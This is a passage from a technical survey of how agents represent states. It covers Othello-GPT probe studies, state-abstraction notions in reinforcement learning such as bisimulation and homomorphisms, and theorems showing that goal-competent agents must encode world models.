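The probe labels handle passes less well. Nanda and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, assigned "mine" and "yours" by whether the move number was odd or even. After an odd number of passes, this method labels the mover's discs "yours", so a network that tracked the turn correctly would appear to have the whole board reversed.

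Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game. They suggest that the network may not need a perfect representation of the board at that point, or may fail to compute one. Reversed labels after passes could also contribute to the drop, since most passes occur late in the game.

The relative code does not depend on this shortcut. Baldwin converted the labels using the true side to move, and linear probes still scored above 97% in layers 5 to 8. Baldwin trained a new network, so the small difference from Nanda and colleagues' 99.6% doesn't measure the effect of the labels.

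### Evidence that the network carries the turn

The original study already contained evidence that the network had kept track of whose turn it was. A probe can recover a disc's colour only if the activations contain both the relative label and the side to move, or something equivalent. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes classified more than 98% of squares correctly from the activations for a single move, so both facts must have been recoverable in nearly all positions.

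Baldwin trained a linear probe in each layer to predict which colour moves next, and the probes quickly exceeded 99% accuracy. This is a modest result, because the turn nearly always follows from the number of moves played, which Baldwin considers easy to extract. Accuracy after passes would be more informative, but Baldwin does not report it separately. For most positions, the source of the signal doesn't matter, because the turn in any form is enough to recover the colours.

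Baldwin then tested whether the network uses its information about whose turn it is. In one example White was to move, and Baldwin added the "black to play" direction after the first layer. If later layers build the board relative to the player about to move, this edit should swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. The board code didn't change immediately, but the network rebuilt it over the middle layers to fit the new turn. The predicted moves then matched Black's legal moves, except that they included two illegal squares. These errors seem to come from the rebuilt board, which was not an exact reversal of the true one.

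Across many positions, the edit failed most often in the first few moves of a game and worked consistently after that. It was most effective in the first layer and had to be stronger in later layers. This suggests that the network uses the turn while it is working out the board, so an edit in a later layer has to change a board that is already largely complete. The edit's effect is stronger evidence that the network uses the turn than the probe's accuracy is, because editing a signal that the network did not use would not have changed the board or the moves.

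Othello-GPT also usually predicts a legal move after a pass. Garg found that the original network's top prediction was legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. A network that always treated the players as alternating would assign moves to the wrong player after a pass, so it should do much worse. This evidence is imperfect because passes come late, when a large share of the remaining empty squares may be legal anyway. It also concerns only whether the network tracks which discs belong to the player about to move, which a network could do without representing which player is Black.

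The same caution applies to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), whose linear probes distinguished legal moves from moves that would have been legal only for the opponent. If the opponent played such a move, it would enclose the mover's discs between two of the opponent's, so the relative board is enough to identify it. The result shows that the network separates the two players but adds little evidence about absolute colour.

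All these results come from networks trained on random games. The version trained on championship games is less consistent. Cao and colleagues recount Vafa and colleagues' finding that it does not always treat the same board as the same state.

### What the failed probe measured

Garg's recheck shows how much the choice of frame can change the apparent result for the same network. Garg first measured how well a simple model could predict the board from a summary of the moves that records which player placed each disc but ignores flips. With squares labelled black, white or empty, this baseline reached 80% accuracy, so the linear probe's 74.5% gave no sign that the network tracked flips. With squares labelled mine, yours or empty, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 98.6%, which closes about 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

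Nanda and colleagues similarly warned of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Someone watching a game naturally labels the pieces black and white, but "mine" and "yours" are more useful labels for predicting both players' moves in turn. The failure of a linear probe for black and white showed only that colour was not linearly decodable, not that Othello-GPT had lost the distinction between different boards.

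## Representations that merge different states

The relative board in Othello loses at most one bit of information about the state, and usually none, but some other relative descriptions lose more. A representation is *lossy* if at least two states that can occur share both the same code and the same values of the agent's context variables. Researchers call this *aliasing*. The conditional entropy H(S|Z, C) measures the loss, and is above zero exactly when the representation is lossy. In the examples below, the agent can observe its whole state, so all the remaining uncertainty comes from the representation.

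### Five cells and one distance

Five cells are in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and the goal is cell 3. The agent is equally likely to be in any of the five cells. It can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the goal. The agent stores only its distance to the goal.

A distance of 0 identifies cell 3. A distance of 1 fits cells 2 and 4, and a distance of 2 fits cells 1 and 5, so in four cases out of five the agent lacks one bit:

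H(S|Z) = ⅘ × 1 = 0.8 bits,

out of the log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits needed to identify a cell. The goal never moves, so knowing its location does not reduce the loss. The missing fact is the agent's side of the goal.

The *value* of a state is the total reward that the best policy collects from it, here minus the distance to the goal. The distance code therefore preserves the value of every cell exactly, but it loses the choice between left and right, because the agent should move right from cell 2 and left from cell 4, which are the same distance from the goal. Under any fixed rule that turns distances into moves, the agent never reaches the goal from at least one side. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step eventually reaches the goal, but takes on average 4 moves from distance 1 and 6 from distance 2, instead of 1 and 2.

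A slightly longer memory would solve the problem. If the agent moves left and remembers both the move and its previous distance, it can tell which side it is on by checking whether the distance fell.

Different actions would also let the agent choose correctly using this code. Suppose the agent chooses between "towards" and "away", and its body turns these into movements. "Towards" is then best at both distances, so the agent doesn't need to remember which side the goal is on. Its body still has to respond to the side, for example through a motor that follows a magnet at the goal.

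| Code | Bits lost | Value of the cell | Choice of left or right | Choice of towards or away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell number | 0 | kept | kept | kept |
| Distance to the goal | 0.8 | kept | lost | kept |
| Side of the goal (left, right or at it) | 0.8 | lost | kept | kept |
| One constant symbol | 2.32 | lost | lost | kept |

*What each code preserves when the goal is in the middle.*

A representation that keeps only the distance loses as many bits as one that keeps only the side, but an agent that moves left and right can act perfectly if it knows only the side and will act badly if it knows only the distance. The number of bits lost therefore doesn't determine how much worse the agent acts.

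Suppose the goal is now in cell 5, but the code and the actions "towards" and "away" are still defined relative to the middle. Cells 2 and 4 still share a code, but their values are now −3 and −1, and the best action is "towards" in cell 2 and "away" in cell 4. The code therefore determines neither the value nor the best action. If the actions were "left" and "right", the agent would not need the code to choose between them, since "right" is best everywhere. If the code were the distance from the new goal, the five distances from 0 to 4 would identify all five cells, and the code would be an invertible recoding.

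### From bisimulation to the best action alone

Reinforcement learning researchers call the deliberate merging of states *state abstraction*. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders the main kinds by how much merged states must have in common.

The finest kind in their ordering that still merges states is *bisimulation*, for which the standard reference is Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

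R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), summing over the states s′ in G.

Here R is the expected reward. Each action must bring the same expected reward from both states and the same chance of landing in each group. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. The kitchen's wallpaper doesn't affect the task, so kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper can share a group.

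The definition is circular because it uses the groups to test the grouping. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) provides an algorithm that starts from a coarse partition and finds the coarsest refinement that passes the test. In the five-cell row with the goal in the middle, the algorithm can start by separating the goal from the other four cells, because only the goal has no further costs. When the actions are "towards" and "away", cells 2 and 4 can reach the goal in one move and cells 1 and 5 cannot, so the four cells split into two pairs. Each action now takes both cells of a pair to the same group, so the splitting stops, and the final groups are those of the distance code.

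With "left" and "right", the splitting continues until every cell is in its own group. Moving right reaches the goal from cell 2 but not from cell 4, so those two cells separate. Moving left takes an agent in cell 5 to cell 4 but leaves an agent in cell 1 where it is, so cells 1 and 5 separate too.

Coarser abstractions require merged states to agree on less. The *optimal action-value*, written Q*(s, a), is the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the row with "towards" and "away", small changes to cell 5 show which conditions still allow it to be grouped with cell 1.

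| What merged states must share | A change at cell 5 that this condition allows |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | none of the changes below |
| Optimal value of every action | "towards" jumps straight to the goal but costs 2 |
| Best action and its value | "away" costs 3 |
| Best action only | "towards" costs 4 |

*Each condition also allows the changes in the rows above it.*

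After the first change, "towards" still has a value of −2 and "away" a value of −3 from both cells. Only the route and the timing of the penalties differ, but the cells are no longer bisimilar. The second change makes "away" worse from cell 5 than from cell 1, which doesn't affect an agent that never chooses it. The third lowers the value of cell 5 from −2 to −5, although "towards" remains the best action.

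Li, Walsh and Littman include one more condition, between bisimulation and the optimal action-values, which requires merged states to give each action the same value under every policy. Their ordering holds only if these policies treat merged states alike. The jump from cell 5 fails this condition too. A policy that moves towards the goal at distance 2 and away from it at distance 1 reaches the goal from cell 5 but goes back and forth forever from cell 1.

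*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* restates an earlier theorem that planning with merged states still yields an optimal policy under every condition except the last, which preserves only the best action. That condition guarantees that an optimal policy exists for the merged states, but an agent that plans or learns from averages over each group may not find it.

For example, suppose an agent starts in either a rich room or a poor room, with equal probability. "Take" ends the episode with 10 coins in the rich room and 1 in the poor room. "Nibble" yields 8 coins in the rich room and moves the agent to the poor room, where nibbling yields nothing and ends the episode. "Take" is best in both rooms, since 10 is more than 8 + 1 and 1 is more than 0. If the agent merges the rooms and averages over them, "take" appears to be worth 5.5 coins. "Nibble" appears to yield 8 coins half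 the time and then return the agent to the same merged room, so the estimated value V of repeated nibbling satisfies V = ½ × (8 + V), which gives V = 8. The agent therefore nibbles, which is the wrong choice in both rooms.

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, describe the same failure for Q-learning, a standard method that learns action-values from experience. They add that searching directly for a good policy may still succeed.

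The test environment, a small grid, shows how far each condition can reduce the number of states. Besides the two grid coordinates, each state includes a colour and a counter, each of which can take d values. The counter is irrelevant, and the colour affects only the reward for an action that changes the colour, which the agent never needs. Preserving all optimal action-values therefore requires the colour and both coordinates, preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires a single coordinate. The number of states grows with d² in the original environment and with d under the first condition, but does not depend on d under the other two. However, planning with the single coordinate gave a suboptimal policy.

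The same ideas apply to agents that see only part of the state, except that the groups contain histories instead of states. Zhang and colleagues use *causal states*, the coarsest grouping in which all histories in a group give the same prediction of the future, and prove a correspondence with bisimulation. The grouping depends on what counts as the future. If the robot's camera records the wallpaper, a code that must predict every future image has to keep the wallpaper, even though the dishes don't depend on it. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) applies the ordering to agents built on language models.

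### Mirror images and relabelled actions

Bisimulation compares each action with the same action in another state, so it cannot merge cells 1 and 5 when the actions are "left" and "right". An MDP homomorphism can, because it translates the actions separately in each state. When its state map f merges states, the condition on transitions becomes

P̄(f(s′) | f(s), g_s(a)) = Σ P(s″ | s, a), summing over all states s″ with the same code as s′,

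and rewards must match as well. In the row, f is the distance to the goal. The action map g_s sends "right" to "towards" in cells 1 and 2, and "left" to "towards" in cells 4 and 5.

In *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ravindran and Barto (2001) give the example of a square grid with the goal in one corner. Moving east from a cell on one side of the diagonal is equivalent to moving north from its mirror image on the other side. Dean and Givan's method cannot merge any cells of this grid, but a homomorphism merges each cell with its mirror image. Ravindran and Barto prove that each action has the same optimal value as the abstract action it maps to. They also prove that an optimal policy for the smaller problem can be "lifted" to an optimal policy for the original by replacing each abstract action with an original action that g_s maps to it.

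That replacement depends on s. To turn "towards" into "left" or "right", the agent, or the body that carries out its commands, must have access to the side, which f discarded. A homomorphism therefore shows that a planner can ignore the side while choosing what to do, but not that an agent that remembers only the distance could carry out the plan with left and right moves.

A representation of walking can also merge different states. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, points out that "advance the free leg" means a command to the right leg when the left is planted, and vice versa. A controller can plan in terms of the free leg, but something has to keep track of which leg that is.

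*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) describes these classic notions as mainly capturing two operations, removing features and merging symmetric states. Other natural merges fail their conditions. For example, a robot that records only which room it is in cannot assign one fixed probability to reaching the next room, because the probability depends on the door by which it entered. Cipollone and colleagues let the prediction also depend on the previous room, which restores some of the missing information without recording the exact position.

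### Wrong transitions and correct values

A predictive model can also be wrong about where actions lead and still give the right values. A model is *value-equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if looking one step ahead gives the same expected sum of reward and discounted next-state value in both. Value equivalence is a property of models, whereas the abstractions above are ways of grouping states.

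In the earlier five-cell example, the goal is in the middle and the actions are "left" and "right". Suppose the agent knows its exact cell, but its model replaces the destination of every move with the mirror-image cell. Moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, but the model predicts cell 4. Both cells are one step from the goal, so the predicted value is correct. The predicted value is also correct for every other move, so an agent that observes its cell and looks one step ahead always chooses well, even though its model predicts the wrong cell for every move that doesn't end at the goal.

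If the agent used the model to plan a whole sequence of moves from cell 1 and carried it out without making further observations, it would move right and then left, returning to cell 1.

A new goal also exposes the error. If the goal moves to cell 5, the model predicts that moving left from cell 2 reaches it, because that move actually leads to cell 1, the mirror image of cell 5. Once in cell 1, the agent pushes against the wall forever, because the model predicts that moving left again will reach the goal. Letcher and colleagues have studied goals that break value equivalence.

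### A board whose side to move is forgotten

In ordinary Othello, the number of discs usually shows which colour is to move. Suppose instead that a coin toss before each game determines whether all the colours are swapped, including those of the four starting discs and the player who moves first. Each relative board, which labels discs as the mover's or the opponent's, is then equally likely to arise with Black or White to move. An agent that stores the relative board but not which colour is to move loses exactly 1 bit of information.

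This representation is lossy by the definition above, but an agent whose only goal is to win with whichever colour it has doesn't need the lost information. Two positions that differ only by a swap of the colours have the same legal squares, and each move leads to the same relative board. If the opponent also plays the same way with either colour, the chances of winning are equal too. Merging the two positions is therefore a bisimulation, and it doesn't require relabelled actions because a move is a square in both positions.

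The agent's indifference to colour depends on all of these conditions. If the goal is to finish with more black discs than white, the agent should try to win as Black and lose as White, so the best move on the same relative board can depend on its colour. Colour would also matter against an opponent who plays worse as White, since a risky move might work only when that opponent is White. Even if no goal involves colour, an agent that ignores it cannot predict whether a camera above the board will record its next disc as black or white.

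An invertible recoding of the state preserves the information needed for every task, but a code that is *lossless for one task* may discard information that another task requires. For example, the distance code discards information the agent needs when the goal moves from the middle to the end.

### Trading bits for reward

In many environments no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman note in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017), so exact merging is often impossible. One remedy is to merge states whose optimal action-values differ by at most a small amount ε. The resulting groups are not unique, because state A may be within ε of B, and B within ε of C, while A and C are further apart. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* lists a version that avoids this ambiguity by dividing the range of values into intervals of fixed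 width and merging states whose action-values fall into the same intervals.

Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, average the behaviour of merged states instead, and limit the damage with the bound

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [K_r + γ/(1 − γ) × δ × K_p/2].

K_r is the largest error that averaging introduces in a reward, K_p is the largest total error in an action's transition probabilities, and δ is the range of rewards in the merged problem. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

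Suppose "towards" succeeds nine times in ten on the left of the five-cell row and eight times in ten on the right, and the agent otherwise stays put. Averaging gives a success rate of 0.85 on both sides. The rewards are unaffected, so K_r = 0. The probabilities of moving and of staying are each wrong by 0.05, so K_p = 0.1. The penalty per step is 1 before the goal and 0 afterwards, so δ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20 × 9 × 0.05 = 9, and the largest possible discounted penalty is 10. The actual loss is zero, because "towards" is still the best action everywhere. Ravindran and Barto explain that such bounds can be very loose because an optimal policy depends only on the ranking of the actions.

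*Rate-distortion theory*, which began with Shannon, makes the trade between information and accuracy explicit. The *rate* is the number of bits that the code keeps about the state, I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), and the *distortion* is the average error that the compression causes. Rosas applies the idea to states and actions together, choosing codes that minimize

I(Z; S) + λ I(B; S, A | Z) + β D,

where B is the code for the action A, and λ sets the price of information about actions. D measures how much the rewards and consequences of the original state–action pairs differ from those of the pairs that represent them. A small β favours short codes, and a large β favours accurate ones. The codes can be random, so two states may share a code some of the time.

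Rosas also proposes a rule for choosing β during planning. The agent starts with a coarse code and switches to a finer one when the remaining error in its solution is about as small as the error the code causes. Rosas tested this on three small benchmarks: finding a way through four rooms, driving a taxi passenger to a destination, and fetching a key to open a door.

| Benchmark | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rate-distortion code |
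|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% |

*State–action pairs remaining, as a share of the original number. For the rate-distortion code, this is an effective number calculated from the bits it keeps when its policy first performs optimally.*

Exact bisimulation merged no states in Taxi, DoorKey or Four Rooms. Relabelling actions helped greatly in Taxi and DoorKey but hardly at all in Four Rooms, where most of the rate-distortion code's savings came from discarding information about the state. The rate-distortion codes could be smaller than the exact ones because they are allowed errors in the values as long as the resulting policy is still optimal. The savings depend on the task, and Taxi needed a relatively detailed code before performance improved.

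In a fourth benchmark, the agent keeps a ring of computers running, and each computer is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down. A ring of N computers has 2^N states. As N grew, codes that achieved 99% of the reward possible with full detail kept a smaller share of the information about states and actions. They mostly recorded local patterns of failure, such as how many adjacent computers were down. These environments are small enough to write out in full as tables, so the results don't show how far an agent could compress its state while learning in a larger environment.

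## What the necessity theorems require of a representation

*Necessity theorems* identify information that an agent must contain if it performs well over some family of goals. The agent can forget information that its goals don't require. For example, a robot rewarded for standing on tile can forget its column, and an Othello player who only wants to win can forget which colour it has.

The necessity theorems below restrict either the agent's partition, that is, which histories share a code, or only its behaviour, whatever produces it. None of them restricts the form of the code, as a theorem would if it required compass directions instead of "ahead" and "behind".

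### Memory for a goal that comes later

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth's agent observes X, which is evidence about an unknown state S, and stores a summary M of X. It then learns which "game" it is playing, meaning how its output and the state together determine the payoff. It chooses its output using only M and the game. The agent maximizes its expected payoff and, to save storage, keeps only as much information in M as this requires.

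For example, a robot must fetch a parcel that is in either a north room or a south room, and it has time to search only one. An early clue puts the probability that the parcel is in the north room at 90%, 60% or 20%. Later the robot learns which of two games it is playing. In one game the parcel is worth 1 coin in either room, and in the other it is worth 1 coin in the north room and 3 in the south.

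| Probability of the north room | Best search, equal payoffs | Best search, south pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | north | north |
| 60% | north | south |
| 20% | south | south |

If the payoffs are always equal, two codes are enough, because the 90% and 60% clues lead to the same search. If either game can occur, any two clues lead to different searches in at least one game, so the robot needs three codes. Wentworth calls a set of games "sufficiently rich" if any two different *posteriors* (probability distributions over the state after an observation) lead to different choices in at least one game.

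If two observations lead to the same posterior, each output has the same expected payoff after either one, so the same output is best in every game and a minimal memory stores the same summary for both. If they lead to different posteriors, some game requires different outputs, which an agent that had stored the same summary for both could not produce. M therefore groups observations exactly as the posterior does, which is what Wentworth means by calling the two isomorphic. The proof assumes that the optimal strategy is unique, although Wentworth argues that the conclusion holds without this assumption.

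This result fixes the partition but not the encoding. The robot may store "90, 60, 20", "A, B, C" or the probability of the south room. Someone reading the memory could not necessarily recover the probabilities, because the best searches and the three codes would have been the same if the clues had meant 95%, 70% and 10%. The memory shows which clues differ in meaning, but what they mean depends on how they relate to the rooms.

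S can stand for any unknown. If S is the current state, M is a state representation. If S also includes unknown transition probabilities, M must also record what the agent has learned about them.

This theorem applies to the inside of the agent because it includes a storage stage. Wentworth also proved a weaker result without that stage, which *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* restates. Under this result, an agent that maximizes expected utility without unnecessary randomness chooses its output as a function of the posterior. A fixed table from observations to outputs can meet that condition without computing a posterior, so the weaker result restricts only behaviour.

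### Either-or goals and transition probabilities

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to fully observed environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and then another on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

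The proof uses goals that can be achieved in two incompatible ways. In the four-cell room with the slippery floor, where a move succeeds nine times in ten, one such goal requires the robot to try to move east from the north-west cell ten times, returning after each attempt. The robot achieves the goal if it starts with a move north and then succeeds at most k times, or if it starts with a move south and then succeeds more than k times. It cannot influence how many attempts succeed, so the only decision that matters is the first move, which commits it to one outcome or the other.

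With k = 8, "at most 8" has a probability of 26%, so the best opening is south. With k = 9, "at most 9" has a probability of 65%, so the best opening is north. Someone who asks an optimal robot for its opening at every k therefore sees the choice change at k = 9. Dividing 9 by the ten attempts gives 0.9, the true success rate. If moves succeeded half the time, the choice would change at k = 5.

An imperfect agent may change its choice too early or too late, because a wrong opening costs little when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. The failure rate limits how far the change can shift. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

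|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

N attempts correspond to a depth of n = 2N + 1, so 50 attempts give a depth of 101. At that depth, with P = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. Making the goals four times as deep halves the bound. Even with a failure rate of 90%, the bound at depth 101 is 0.22, and deeper goals can make it as small as desired.

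Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001, the bound at the same depth and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues studied one-step goals separately. They proved that if an agent is optimal for every goal that must be met immediately after its first action, its policy can't be used to bound any transition probability more tightly than between 0 and 1. Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each state and each set of desired outcomes. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every such list is optimal, whatever those effects are. The list can show that moving east is at least as likely as moving west to reach a certain cell, but not how likely either is.

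### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

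| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

*Mean error of the estimated transition probabilities.*

More training and deeper goals both reduced the error, but increasing the depth beyond 50 helped little. The remaining error probably came from what the agents had learned, so no set of questions could correct it.

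The trend is easier to interpret than the absolute figures. The 20 outcome probabilities for a state and action sum to 1, so they average 0.05, and guessing zero for all of them would give a mean error of only 0.05. The errors in the table are larger, perhaps because they are averaged only over transitions that can occur.

The agents did not meet the theorem's premise, because all of them failed completely on some goals, but low average regret was enough in practice. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved a result for average regret that also covers agents that choose partly at random. With one choice of constants, the average error over all transitions is at most about 1.73/√N plus 1.5 times the average regret, apart from a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Longer goals do not reduce the regret term.

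A more important limitation of the experiment is that each agent had learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The results show that the procedure can recover such a model from choices alone, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

The procedure uses only the agent's policy, which it queries with one goal after another, so the theorem restricts behaviour over a large family of goals. The agent's weights and activations produce that behaviour, so the information must be somewhere in the agent. The theorem does not determine where it is, in what format, or whether the agent plans with it. The procedure recovers the true dynamics, which may differ from what the agent "believes", but Richens and colleagues show that it would recover the agent's own model if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model.

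The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner may fail at most goals. Its choices would then reveal little about the model, even though a probe might find it.

Few agents are equally competent everywhere, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) replaces the single failure rate with guarantees for individual transitions. For each transition, it defines a set of goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability. Good performance on those goals shows that the agent's model of that transition is accurate, but other parts of the model may be inaccurate or missing.

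### Knowing the dynamics without knowing the place

Richens and colleagues left open the case where the agent cannot observe the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) keeps their goals, which refer to the true states, and proves that the transition probabilities can still be recovered (*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*).

If the robot in the slippery room had no sensors, it could still pursue the goal about ten attempts to move east from the north-west cell by choosing its opening move and then wandering at random. It would eventually make the ten attempts without knowing when, and each would succeed with probability 0.9, just as if the robot could see. No strategy can do better, because the success rate of each attempt is fixed. The opening move is again the only decision that matters, and the robot needs information about the 0.9 to choose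 it well for every k.

This robot has a world model but almost no state representation. Cifuentes points out that the robot can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The theorem therefore does not require an agent to distinguish histories that lead to different current states.

Two features of the goals make this possible. First, they do not penalize delay, so an agent that wanders to the right cell does as well as one that walks straight there. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false. Second, the goals refer to states that the agent cannot see. If they referred only to observations, and every state produced the same observation, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, and the agent would need no knowledge of the hidden world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions could be recovered in less extreme cases.

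The proof also covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. An agent with a failure rate of ½ could toss a coin for every opening move and reveal nothing. For N attempts, the error is at most

√[2P(1 − P)L / N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

With P = 0.5, N = 50 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for the deterministic, fully informed agent. Randomness weakens the guarantee, but the agent must still learn the dynamics.

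Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The goal with ten attempts, written out in full, lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, whereas Cifuentes uses goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. With a success rate of 0.9, an optimal agent prefers 21 successes in a row (10.9%) to a single failure (10%), but prefers the single failure to 22 successes in a row (9.8%). Those two choices show that the success rate is between about 0.897 and 0.901. As the goals become deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

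Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, handle hidden states by assuming that episodes restart, so that someone can recreate a history and query the agent repeatedly from the same point. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model of how its observations evolve. Approximate restarts add only a small, bounded error and greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

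### Bets that expose a merged memory

Nayebi's theorems for hidden states also use goals about observations, and they bear directly on what an agent's memory may merge. A *test* T is a sequence of actions and a set of possible observations. After a history h, the actions produce observations in that set with probability p_T(h). The agent bets on whether they will, and the environment then runs the actions, so the bet doesn't affect the outcome.

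Suppose the floor of the four-cell room is no longer slippery, and the robot has a bump sensor that is right three times in four. The robot moves west and then south in one history, and east and then south in another. Both histories end with the reading "carpet, no bump", so a robot that remembers only its latest action and reading cannot tell the south-west cell from the south-east.

The test is to move east and see whether the sensor reports a bump, which has a probability of 25% from the south-west cell and 75% from the south-east cell. A robot that remembered its column could therefore win 75% of its bets from either cell. The forgetful robot must bet "bump" with the same probability x in both cells, so it makes the worse bet with probability x in the south-west and 1 − x in the south-east, which averages ½ for any x. The worse bet wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, a loss of two-thirds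 of the achievable success, so the average regret is one-third.

The general bound follows the same argument. Let γ be a margin such that p_T is at least ½ + γ for one history and at most ½ − γ for the other. A wrong bet then loses at least the fraction

c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

of the achievable success. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories shares a memory and that a randomly drawn test separates the pair by this margin. Then

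average regret ≥ q × c(γ)/2.

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.1, the regret is at least 0.1 × 0.667/2, or about 0.033. An agent with lower regret merges such histories less often.

This theorem restricts the partition by requiring the agent to give some pairs of histories different codes, but it does not determine what those codes are. Nayebi also emphasizes that the requirement covers only distinctions that the goals test. Without the bump sensor, the robot's readings would never depend on its column, so no test could separate the two histories, and the robot could forget its column without any regret.

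Nayebi derives a version of the bound for groups of tests. This bound weakens as a group's share of all tests falls, so it guarantees little about rarely tested distinctions. If only 5% of the tests concern bumps, an overall regret of 0.01 at the same margin still allows q to be as high as 0.6 within that group.

Another corollary concerns facts that change which bet is best. Suppose someone reverses the bump sensor's wiring on some days, and the robot's history shows which kind of day it is. The best bet from the same cell then depends on the kind of day, so a memory that omits it incurs regret, just as one that omits the column does. Context variables such as heading or side to move are necessary for the same reason when the goals test them and the latest observation does not supply them.

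### Even odds and graded odds

A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below 50%. The parcel robot's 90% and 60% clues both favour a bet on the north room, so even-odds bets give it no reason to distinguish between the two clues.

Nayebi proves that the difficulty remains even with unlimited tests. In the counterexample, a hidden coin lands on 0 with probability r > ½, and the agent then observes either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever it does. For any test, the best bet is "yes" if an unbroken run of 0s counts as a success and "no" if it doesn't. This rule is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so an agent could bet perfectly on every test without representing the difference, and no one could infer r from its bets.

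Graded odds remove the limitation. The agent chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. An optimal agent prefers the test when p_T is above λ and the ticket when it is below, so the point at which its choice changes reveals p_T. With K evenly spaced values of λ, Nayebi shows that the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

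2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

With ten values of λ and no regret, the typical error is at most √0.0025, or 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, it is at most 0.15. With a single value of λ, the bound is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, so we again learn little more than which side of 50% the probability is on.

The unequal payoffs in the parcel example work the same way. When the south room pays three times as much, the north room is worth searching only if the probability that the parcel is there is above 75%, which separates the 90% clue from the 60% clue. Wentworth's "sufficiently rich" condition therefore requires much more than many even-odds bets.

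### Two memories that differ only in their labels

Nayebi's bound allows an agent to keep any number of extra distinctions. To find out when two agents must have the same memory, Nayebi adds a minimality condition. Each history has a list of correct answers, one for each test. The answer is "yes" if p_T is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "undecided" otherwise. A memory is minimal if histories with the same list always share a code.

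Nayebi also assumes that whenever two histories have different lists, some test the agent can face has a confident "yes" for one and a confident "no" for the other. As regret approaches zero, the memory must then separate all histories with different lists, and a minimal memory also merges those with the same list. Two agents that meet these conditions partition histories in the same way, so their memories differ at most by an invertible recoding.

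For example, if the tests require only the column, one robot may store it as "east" or "west" and another as 0 or 1. Neither robot can also store the time of day. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either set of labels.

The assumption about tests is demanding, because two histories may differ only in that a test's answer is a confident "yes" after one and undecided after the other. An agent can then merge them without doing worse on any bet, so the conclusion need not hold. The result also applies only to pairs of histories that the evaluation compares, which must end in the same observation, so two agents could meet every condition and still represent other situations differently.

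### Minimum content and exact content

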